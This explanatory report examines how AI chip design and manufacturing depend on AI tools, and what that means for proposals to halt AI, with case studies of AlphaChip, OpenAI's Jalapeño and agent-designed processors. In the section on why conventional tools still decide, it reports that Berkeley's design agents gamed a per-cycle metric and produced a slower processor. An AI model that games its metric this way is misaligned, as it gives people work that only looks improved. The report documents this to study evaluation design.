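# How far AI hardware production depends on AI tools, and what this means for halting AI

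## How an AI chip is made, and what it means to depend on AI

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them, as graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Making these chips is among the most complex kinds of manufacturing. Companies use computers at every stage to draw the circuits, calculate how light will print them, run the factory and check the output for faults. AI now does some of this computing, so it helps make the hardware it runs on.

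*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and one of its plans is a moratorium on making AI chips. If chipmaking has come to depend on AI, a halt to AI might also stop the chip factories, perhaps unintentionally. If AI depends on a steady supply of new chips, closing the factories might be a way to halt AI. The strength of each link depends on the production step, the tool and the kind of halt.

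### From design to server

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the stages in making a chip like the H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip in 2024. Designers write down what the chip must do and turn that into an abstract model of its logic. They then translate the model into a physical blueprint with the help of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which a few companies supply. They simulate the design, scan its code for errors and prove parts of the logic correct. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer and ends with tape-out, when the designers hand the finished files to the factory, or fab.

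Mask makers use those files to produce a set of masks, patterned plates that work like stencils for light. Light bends around features this small, so a mask that matched the wanted pattern would print a distorted one. Engineers therefore calculate how to distort the mask pattern to compensate, a step called computational lithography. Machines then write the corrected pattern onto the plate with light or an electron beam, and inspectors check it for defects. Making a full set takes weeks.

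The fab prints chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes it to light using the mask, etches away what the pattern leaves unprotected, and repeats the process with another material. Hundreds of steps build first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Robots carry and align the wafers, and engineers oversee and maintain the equipment. At the most advanced fabs, a wafer typically spends three months or more in this process.

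Meanwhile, other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from stacked memory chips wired together vertically through the silicon. An H100 has up to six of these stacks beside its processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H100, cuts the processor wafer into individual chips, discards the bad ones, and joins the rest to the memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

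Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's model of the chip supply chain, estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. An accelerator ships roughly ten weeks after its wafer is finished, with a plausible range of eight to fourteen.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. This is the quick part of production. Nvidia has removed the cables, fans and hoses from its newest compute trays to shorten assembly, which used to take hours. The rack also needs many chips besides accelerators. According to EMSNow's *Powering AI*, which summarizes an industry report, one AI server rack contains over 4,500 packaged chips. Most are cheap parts for jobs such as managing power, and together these make up only about a tenth of the chips'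 value.

Going from first specification to working rack takes at least about a year and a half, most of it spent on design.

### Who makes the parts

Very few companies can do the hard steps. The most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) are made on processes labeled 5 nanometers and below. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of world capacity for these chips at about 90%, with a range of 85 to 95%. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives TSMC a lower share, 75% of contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%, but that figure also covers older kinds of chip.

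Three companies supply HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) ranks South Korea's SK Hynix first for the second quarter, though the order may have changed since. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, inferred from export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix earned $7.6 billion.

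TSMC's share of packaging is harder to estimate because the company does not publish its capacity. The closest figure to a market share is a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, that "CoWoS-like" processes would make up 28% of the world's 2026 capacity for this type of packaging, which leaves about 72% for CoWoS itself.

| Part | Makers and shares | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
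| Leading logic chips (5 nm and below) | TSMC about 90%; Samsung, Intel and others the rest | Capacity, estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's CoWoS about 72%; similar processes about 28% | Capacity, forecast for 2026 |

TSMC has rivals. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In packaging, Yole Group's *Status of the Advanced Packaging Industry 2026* (2026) regards Intel's EMIB as the most credible alternative of its type. But these rivals lack volume. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as fully booked in August, with some orders reportedly moving to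 Intel's plant in Malaysia. Geography is another constraint. When Nvidia and TSMC produced their first wafer of Blackwell accelerators in Arizona, the chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for finishing, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* reported.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Closing the packaging lines would therefore affect almost only AI, while closing the leading fabs would also disrupt the supply of phones and laptops.

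### Four kinds of computing

"AI in chipmaking" covers several things that have little in common, though press releases tend to group them together. TSMC's fabs show the differences. IT-Online lists what TSMC runs on Nvidia's products, but the performance figures come from the two companies, which have an incentive to choose flattering ones.

Ordinary computers running conventional software still do most of the work. They store the design files, track each wafer and control the machines. This doesn't involve training a model or require a GPU.

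GPU-accelerated physics is also conventional software. The program solves known equations for light, chemistry or electric current, and a GPU speeds this up by working on many pieces at once. TSMC calculates masks this way and reports a gain of 20 to 50% in cost-effectiveness or cycle time over ordinary processors. Its chemistry simulations run 50 times faster on average. Nvidia describes Siemens moving its mask-correction and design-checking software to GPUs. People often call all this AI because it runs on AI chips. TSMC's factory scheduling also runs on GPUs, but it belongs with these examples only loosely because it is a large optimization problem with no physics in it.

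Narrow machine learning uses models trained for a single task. TSMC reduces hundreds of thousands of process measurements to inputs for models that keep the process steady, and it uses image-recognition models to sort defects a few nanometers wide. These are AI systems, but they cannot hold a conversation.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are newer to chipmaking and are used mainly in design. They often work as agents, running other software through many steps on their own. At the SEMICON West trade show in 2025, Mukesh Khare of IBM said that agents had raised productivity in the company's software development by at least 50%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*. He said IBM expected at least as large a gain in chip design.

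Almost every proposal to halt AI targets general-purpose models. If a government shut down only those, ordinary computers, physics calculations and narrow models would keep running. Most work inside a fab would continue, and the shutdown would affect chip design far more than chip manufacturing.

However, the physics calculations and much of the machine learning run on accelerators, and some plans for a halt would restrict those chips. Barnett and colleagues say that monitoring could mean shutting AI chips off completely or permitting some verified workloads. A complete shutdown would stop TSMC's mask calculations as well as chatbots. If verified workloads were permitted, TSMC would have to satisfy inspectors about what its GPUs were doing.

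A fab might seek an exemption as a small user of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers exempting sites that have few AI chips. But it also raises the concern that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large covert training run, so inspectors may need to watch even fairly small sites. Whether a fab's computing cluster was exempt would depend on how the agreement was worded.

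### Three meanings of "halt"

A halt can stop training, so that nobody builds a more capable model; stop models from running, which would take existing chatbots and agents out of use; or stop the production of AI chips. A government could adopt any of these measures without the others. Barnett and colleagues also treat post-training, the work of adapting and improving a model after its main training run, as something authorities might have to restrict separately from the main run.

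For a chipmaker, a stop to training is the mildest kind of halt, because the models it already uses keep working. Narrow models could be an exception. Defects change as processes and inspection tools change, so a defect classifier needs retraining from time to time. Many proposals restrict only training that uses a large amount of computation, which would not affect such small models, but a ban on all training would gradually make them less accurate. A stop to running models would immediately disrupt work wherever engineers use agents.

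Judging by the four kinds of computing, halting only general-purpose models would mostly slow chip design, while shutting down all accelerators would also affect production in the fab.

Halting chip production would not directly stop AI, because accelerators already in data centers would go on training and running models. New accelerators would also keep arriving for a while. Wafers finished on the day the fabs closed would become accelerators about ten weeks later, and there is also stock in warehouses. Nvidia's inventories in January 2026 stood at $21.4 billion at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of that to GPUs. Buyers might see little difference for the first three months after the fabs closed.

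Barnett and colleagues still think a production moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades. They argue that progress relies on using ever more chips, and that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They also value the measure's simplicity, since rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a few dozen advanced fabs are idle, without inspecting what any chip is computing. They think controlling existing chips would help but may not be necessary.

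*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* takes a more demanding position. This set of policy sketches, published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that stopping new chip production would be simple because there are so few suppliers. But it also calls for monitoring existing chips and limiting research into algorithms, because better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work.

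The main disagreement between them is whether enough hardware already exists. Barnett and colleagues concede that the success of their moratorium depends on how soon it comes. Writing in 2025, they cited forecasts that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold within two years. Every quarter of production since then has weakened the case for a moratorium that leaves installed chips alone.

### If the tool were withdrawn

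"Dependence", like "halt", is an ambiguous word. How often a company uses a tool is a poor measure of how much it depends on it, since it may barely miss a tool it uses every day and be stuck without one it rarely uses. A better test is to suppose the tool is withdrawn and ask what would change after a day, a quarter and a chip generation of about two years.

A different kind of problem shows up at each interval. Within a day, losses show only in whatever controls the machines at that moment. A quarter is slightly longer than the ten weeks between a finished wafer and a shipped accelerator, so by then a problem in the fab has reached customers. Losses in design take longest to appear, because the chips now on sale were designed long ago and their masks already exist. Two years is a round figure for the time between chip generations. Google deployed its first four TPU generations 27, 15 and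 15 months apart, according to Grunewald and Phenicie.

Some tools turn out merely to save time. IBM's engineers, without their agents, would write the same software more slowly.

Other tasks could be done with older methods, but more slowly and at greater expense. An Nvidia manager said at SEMICON West that GPUs speed up the simulation of how manufacturing steps shape a transistor by 20 to 100 times. At the upper figure, a simulation that now takes an hour would take just over four days on the old hardware. Engineers would run fewer simulations and rely more on test wafers, which are expensive and take up fab capacity. At the same event, an executive of the materials company Merck KGaA gave an early estimate that algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to develop a material, in which case working without them would double it.

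Some tools have no fallback. Computers position a wafer to within a few nanometers, for example, and no technician could do that by hand.

A tool that only saves labor can also become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should. Khare recalled at SEMICON West that engineers once designed chips by hand, until EDA software took over the physical drawing. At first, a designer who lost the software could go back to drawing by hand. That is no longer possible, because an accelerator today has tens of billions of transistors, and designing a chip at the 5-nanometer generation costs over half a billion dollars even with the software. AI design tools could become indispensable in the same way if companies stop employing people who know the older method, or commit to schedules they can meet only with AI.

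## Google's TPU: chip layouts drawn by reinforcement learning

Since 2020, a neural network has arranged parts of Google's TPUs. It does floorplanning, which means deciding where a chip's large components go before anyone routes the wires between them. Google's researchers reported in 2021 that their method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months. Other chip-design researchers have disputed this ever since. Much of the dispute is about how good the older methods are, which affects how much Google would lose without the tool.

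### What floorplanning involves

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, and lay out each separately. A block contains up to a few hundred macros, mostly memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A file called the netlist records which parts connect. Standard cells are so small that software can treat them as points and spread them out well. Macros are bulky and can't overlap, so they are much harder to place. If two connected macros sit far apart, the signal between them uses more power and may arrive too late. If too many wires have to cross the same area, some won't fit.

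Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) describe the traditional method at Google in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. Designers try an arrangement, wait up to 72 hours for EDA software to evaluate it, then adjust it and try again, often for months. Trying every arrangement is hopeless, because they calculated that 1,000 clusters of components can be placed on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways. The equivalent number for the board game Go is 10³⁶⁰.

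### How the method works

Google later named the method AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The researchers set up floorplanning as a game that the program plays over and over:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the empty block into a grid, typically of about 30 rows and 30 columns.
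2. The program takes the macros one at a time, largest first. For each macro, a neural network calculates a probability for every grid cell from the netlist and the macros already in place. A filter rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and the program draws one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by the probabilities.
3. When all the macros are down, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, and pushes overlapping ones apart.
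4. The program calculates the reward for the finished layout. Until this point the reward is zero.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the network to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the game starts again.

The reward for a layout is:

*R = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density*

Every term is a penalty, so the best layout has the score closest to zero. To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points, adds its width to its height, and sums over all groups. Congestion is the average crowding of wires in the worst tenth of grid cells, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. In the 2021 experiments, λ and γ were both 0.01. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier version that had no density term and relied on the filter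 alone.

This formula stands in for what designers want, which is a fast, small chip that uses little power. EDA software needs hours to calculate those qualities, and training takes tens of thousands of layouts, so the reward has to be computable in milliseconds. The formula doesn't include timing or power, but the researchers counted on short wires to improve both.

At the end, engineers fix the macros in place, and a commercial EDA tool moves the standard cells to their final positions. AlphaChip does one step of the work and still needs conventional software for other steps.

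Before laying out a new block, Google pre-trains the network on blocks from earlier TPUs. The largest pre-training set in 2021 had 20 blocks, and training on it took 48 hours on 20 GPUs. Google then trains the network further on the new block for up to six hours on 16 GPUs. In Google's tests, a pre-trained network did better after 12 hours of further training than a network trained from scratch did after 24 hours. If this holds generally, the tool should improve with every chip Google designs.

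### Google's results

In their 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five TPU blocks that the network had not seen. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU, and with those produced by RePlAce, an academic program that models components as electric charges repelling one another. They measured the results with a commercial EDA tool.

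By the paper's criteria, three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable because signals would arrive too late or wires would be too crowded. The results of AlphaChip and the engineers were much closer. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst-case timing violation on all five blocks. Their wires were shorter on three blocks and very slightly longer on two, or about 2% shorter on average. They used less power on three blocks, including 12% less on one, and more on the other two. AlphaChip's larger advantage was speed, since the engineers had worked for months.

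The 2020 preprint compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. An annealing program starts from a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and, early on, some of the bad changes to avoid getting stuck. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran it 128 times per block with different settings and kept the best result. The wires were 14% longer than AlphaChip's on average, and congestion was 24% higher.

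### The critics and the reply

Outsiders could not rerun these tests because Google kept the TPU blocks confidential. It made the code open source in January 2022, except for two components that it released only in compiled form. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), a group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) that included two of RePlAce's developers, reverse-engineered those components. They then tested the method on three public processor designs, in 45-nanometer and 12-nanometer versions. A commercial placer from the EDA company Cadence did best, simulated annealing came second and Google's method third.

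A second team inside Google had already reached a similar conclusion, using 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. The team gave simulated annealing more kinds of moves and a better starting layout, and found that it then usually beat reinforcement learning in less time. Google declined to publish the study.

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, combined the two studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the *Nature* paper's method had beaten only weak versions of the older ones, and that the six-hour figure left out pre-training time. He also thought the method was handicapped because it puts macros down one by one on a coarse grid and can't move them afterwards, while annealing can keep rearranging them.

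Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the UCSD group had not run their method as published. They had four main complaints:

- The group did no pre-training. On one public processor, a network without it needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.
- It used 26 programs to generate practice layouts where Google had used 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16.
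- It stopped training before the network had finished improving.
- Its test chips used 45- and 12-nanometer technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometers, where wires get crowded sooner.

They also described a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. This is the best evidence for Google's side because the test was blind and used real TPU blocks. But Google has not released the layouts, and it could not name the two commercial products because their licenses prohibit public comparisons.

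Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Goldie and her co-authors had invented the method. They pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he had not disclosed being an author of the second Google team's study. *Nature* attached a warning to the Goldie team's paper in September 2023, investigated, and removed the warning a year later when it published the team's addendum.

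### The latest tests

The objections about pre-training and computing budget were reasonable, and the UCSD group reran the tests in response. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues started from a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. They used 256 programs to generate layouts, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added 7-nanometer designs. They kept to eight GPUs, citing Google's advice that this was enough. They also strengthened simulated annealing by running 80 copies at once and periodically replacing the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

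One of the designs was a 7-nanometer processor that Google had published with its code. The group tested the released version, which has 133 macros, and a version four times the size.

| Method | Wirelength, 133 macros | Wirelength, 532 macros | Time for 532 macros | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.94 m | 3.89 m | 189 hours | 8 GPUs, 576 processor threads |
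| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 3.42 m | 10 hours | 80 threads |
| Cadence's placer | 0.75 m | 3.05 m | 5 minutes | 16 threads |
| RePlAce | 0.95 m | 3.73 m | 10 minutes | 1 thread |
| Human designer | 0.93 m | 3.83 m | not given | not given |

Google's file lacked the data needed to check timing, so the table covers only estimated wirelength. To check timing, the group reused the three public processors from its first study, including the design in Google's file. It laid out each one in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases, and completed the wiring for every layout. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in more than half. On the two larger processors, human designers did better overall than AlphaChip in five of six cases and needed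 less than 12 hours per design.

Cheng and colleagues also checked how well the reward predicts a good chip. They ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by reward and compared that with their ranking after wiring. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for timing. Better training would not fix this, because the network would only get better at maximizing a reward that is barely related to the chip's speed.

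Google's side was partly right about pre-training. Without it, AlphaChip failed altogether on the 532-macro design, but on a smaller design, a network trained from scratch did about as well as a pre-trained one in about the same time.

The new tests may still understate what Google gets from the tool. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the researchers recommend pre-training on one's own blocks, and nobody else has Google's archive of TPU blocks. Markov noted that in Google's follow-up work, pre-training improved quality only when it used earlier versions of the same design. Google may have such versions whenever it revises a chip.

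Researchers still treat chip placement as an unsolved problem. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many practice layouts, and favors a reward learned from experts' layouts over a hand-written formula. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to guide a specialized placement program.

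### Use in real chips

Google has nevertheless kept using AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (a year later) and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation (October 2022). Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* also credits AlphaChip with layouts in the seventh generation.

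It is unclear whether AlphaChip drew any of the layouts for the eighth-generation TPU, which Google announced in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026), Broadcom designed that generation's training chip and MediaTek designed the chip for running models. MediaTek could have used AlphaChip on its chip, since it has adapted the method for its own products, as Google DeepMind reported in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

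Markov attributes this to "dogfooding", companies' habit of using their own products even when they are inferior. Many blocks don't limit a chip's speed, so a mediocre layout there does little harm. Goldie and colleagues called this explanation absurd, since TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the tool. They are probably right that Google would not knowingly accept worse chips for the sake of a research paper. But a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being better than another tool's, so the TPU counts don't show whether Google's tool produced better layouts.

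Commercial optimizers have a similar record. Synopsys's DSO.ai, launched in 2020, uses reinforcement learning to search for good settings for the company's conventional design software, a job that engineers otherwise do by hand. Synopsys announced in early 2023 that customers had used it in 100 commercial tape-outs. This shows that customers find it useful, but not how much worse their chips would have been without it. In academic work on the same idea, settings found by reinforcement learning made wires up to 11% shorter than an engineer's settings did. Customers who lost DSO.ai could still use the design software and choose the settings themselves.

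### What Google would lose

If Google lost AlphaChip tomorrow, the loss would affect its next chip, as with any design tool. Its designers would use a commercial placer or arrange the macros themselves, as they presumably still do for the blocks that AlphaChip doesn't draw. Markov also suggested that simulated annealing could replace the neural network inside Google's existing system. Simulated annealing runs on a single server with ordinary processors, so it would still work if every AI accelerator were shut down. AlphaChip is not indispensable, although Google has used it regularly in production for several generations of chips.

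It is harder to judge how much Google would lose. If the UCSD results are right, it would lose nothing, and switching to Cadence's placer might even improve the chips. If Google's 2021 figures are right, wires would be about 2% longer and engineers would spend months on work that now takes hours. Google says the tool's advantage over human designers has grown with each chip generation since, so the loss could be larger today.

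Both sets of results could be correct if TPU blocks differ enough from public designs. Markov suspected that TPU blocks are less tightly packed than most commercial chips, which would make them easier to lay out. Repeating the 2020 blind comparison on recent TPU blocks with current commercial tools would test this, but only Google has the blocks, and it would need the vendors' permission to publish the result.

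## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a chip designed with the company's own models

AlphaChip only arranges components. General-purpose models can help with far more of chip design, because much of it consists of writing and testing code. The best-known example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI accelerator. OpenAI built it for inference (running models rather than training them) and used its own models in the design.

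OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. It credited close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and the use of its models "to accelerate parts of the design and optimization process". Of these three, the summary at the top of the announcement mentioned only the models.

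### When the nine months began

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI said at the Hot Chips conference in August that its engineers began writing the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) code in February 2025 and taped out in November. RTL code is a program-like description of a chip's logic, from which software produces the physical layout. These nine months therefore leave out the work on the chip's overall architecture. A slide in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count development time from when OpenAI hired the first team members.

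| Starting point | Date | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hires | Mid-2024 | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | About a year |
| First RTL code | February 2025 | Nine months |

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the norm used to be 18 months to two years. He didn't specify when that period starts. If it starts with the architecture, OpenAI cut the usual time by a third to a half. If it starts with hiring, OpenAI's 16 months is only a little below the norm.

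Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that taping out a chip in nine months is different from having a product in nine months. The first chips arrived in May 2026, six months after tape-out, and a revised version reportedly gets up to 25% more performance per watt. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, about two years after the architecture concept.

### What the models did

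OpenAI's engineers wrote more than half of the chip's core in XLS, an open-source system that began at Google. XLS lets engineers describe circuits in something close to an ordinary programming language, then translates the description into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), this suited language models because engineers could ask a model to analyze, change or write parts of the design as code and then check the result.

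The most specific results are for arithmetic circuits. OpenAI had its models search for versions that were smaller or faster or used less power, and reported improvements over human designs of 56% for one type of multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps running totals. The units that do the chip's matrix arithmetic shrank by 10%. As in the AlphaChip dispute, these gains are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into the human designs.

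ETN's *OpenAI optimoi ensimmäisen oman piirinsä tekoälyagenteille* reported that OpenAI also used AI to explore design options and shorten the rounds of design and testing. Engineers were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL.

After the first chips came back, the models helped write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's heavy calculations. In one test, a kernel started at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical speed and reached 88.94% after about 40 hours of this work.

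OpenAI has not disclosed which models did which tasks. Infobae reported that the team started with models such as o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, and ended with unreleased ones, some of them specialized in chip design. Broadcom did most of the physical design. Ho promised only that work on future chips would go faster than without AI, not that it would also take nine months.

### Other reasons for the speed

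In June, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggested that Broadcom might have saved time by reusing circuits from other customers' chips. Ho later said that the compute die reused some interface designs but that most of its RTL was new. Broadcom's help could still explain the time saved, because its engineers had experience with the physical design of accelerators, including Google's TPUs.

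OpenAI also chose a design that was easier to finish. Ho described "pragmatic trade-offs", such as avoiding 3D stacking and optical connections inside the package. The core has 64 slices, each paired with its own share of the memory, so engineers could presumably design one slice and repeat it. XLS would have saved some typing and checking even without a language model. The team was also small, averaging under 100 people, and very good by Ho's account.

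The dates also suggest that AI explains only a modest share of the nine months. The design work, which set the record, took place in 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. Ho said that by May 2026, when kernel work began, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had improved so much that it shocked his own team. AI may explain more of the speed of the next chips.

### How a design agent works

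OpenAI has given few details of its workflow, but the startup Verkor has published a step-by-step account of a similar one. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word document describing a simple processor and let it run for 12 hours. The agent consists of general-purpose models that can run commands, edit files and start further copies of themselves. It works like this:

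1. The agent writes a design proposal. Another copy of the model reviews it by tracing test cases through the processor, one clock cycle at a time.
2. The agent writes RTL code for each module, along with tests, and corrects the module until it passes.
3. It connects the modules and runs programs on a simulation of the whole processor. A test compares the results with those of Spike, an established simulator for the same family of processors.
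4. If the two differ, the agent searches the recorded signals for the cause, changes the code and runs the test again.
5. Once the programs run correctly, layout tools produce a physical design and report how long signals take to travel along each path. The agent rewrites the RTL to shorten the slowest paths, and the tests and layout start over.

In one case, the third value that the simulated processor stored didn't match Spike's. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had jumped to a new place in the program without discarding an instruction it had already fetched, which then ran when it shouldn't have.

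People can keep a larger role. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals for a processor, suggested major changes, approved the work and decided when to stop. AI agents wrote and tested all the code, using 115 simulations and 40 complete layouts for a test chip.

### Why conventional tools still decide

In this loop, a language model proposes a change and conventional software determines whether it works. This check is needed mainly because models misjudge hardware. Krishna and colleagues' agent wrongly reasoned that fewer lines of code would give signals a shorter path, and the timing report exposed the mistake. Without the report, the error would have gone into the design, and engineers can't fix a manufactured chip with a software update. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a set of masks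 for a 2-nanometer chip costs over $30 million. OpenAI used standard EDA software for Jalapeño's final checks, and Ho said there was "no real alternative today".

Agents also pursue whatever the test measures. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents improve an open-source processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. The team first scored designs by instructions completed per clock cycle. The agents raised that number, but one of their best designs needed a clock 2.5 times slower, which cancelled the gain. The team then scored designs by actual running time. In less than a month, the agents produced a processor that ran a standard set of benchmarks 2.34 times as fast as the original, with 85% more instructions completed per cycle and a 27% faster clock.

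The faster clock depended on the manufacturing process. The agents had timing reports only for an old, openly documented 130-nanometer process. When the researchers tried the design in a commercial 16-nanometer process, its slowest path took about 14% longer than the original processor's. The design would still be around 1.6 times as fast overall, but the agents' work on the clock had been wasted. The researchers couldn't give them the 16-nanometer reports because confidentiality agreements cover the data for modern processes. A company such as OpenAI, which runs its own models, may get permission more easily.

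Each round of the Berkeley experiment took 41 hours, mostly for simulation and other evaluation with conventional tools, so a faster language model would have saved little time.

### Designs made almost entirely by agents

Four designs show how much agents can do with little human input. Nobody has made any of them in silicon. Two use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so they can test a design without a fab.

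| Design | What people supplied | Agents' time | Physical stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a simple processor (Verkor) | 219-word document, simulator, manuals | 12 hours | Layout in an academic 7 nm process |
| VerTQ, an accelerator block (Verkor) | One-page brief, research paper, software version | 80 hours | Layout for an FPGA |
| Redwood, an accelerator (Architect Labs) | Specification by two architects | Under two weeks | Running on an FPGA |
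| Frostbite, a processor (Architect Labs) | Target programs and scoring criteria | Not given | Layout in a 7 nm process |

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target in the document. Krishna and colleagues compared its speed to that of an Intel laptop chip from 2011. The document contained more expertise than its length suggests. When Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Simple processors of this type are also common in open-source code, so the models may have seen similar designs in training, though they dismiss this objection.

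VerTQ answers it better. It is hardware for TurboQuant, a method that Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the working memory of a language model. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it. They used a rebuilt agent with models released in April. The agent worked out its own specification from the brief, checked the modules against reference software, and simulated the whole design with data from the language model Qwen3-4B. The simulation covered all 36 of the model's layers but only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few servers for more. The agent also found and fixed a bug in its own exponentiation circuit. Krishna and colleagues now regard human review as the main bottleneck.

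Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, intends its Redwood chip for robots and drones. According to a summary of the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two architects wrote the specification and the AI system wrote everything below it, including the RTL, the tests, formal proofs of correctness and the software to run the chip. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the tests exercised 95% of the code and that the first version loaded onto an FPGA showed no errors.

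On the FPGA, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens (word fragments) per second with a small language model, against 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, whose clock ran four times as fast. The company predicts 49 tokens per second for a version made by Samsung, which is about what the FPGA result implies at the Jetson's clock speed. The company is also preparing to have Redwood manufactured by TSMC. Its staff have worked on more than 80 production chips between them, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*.

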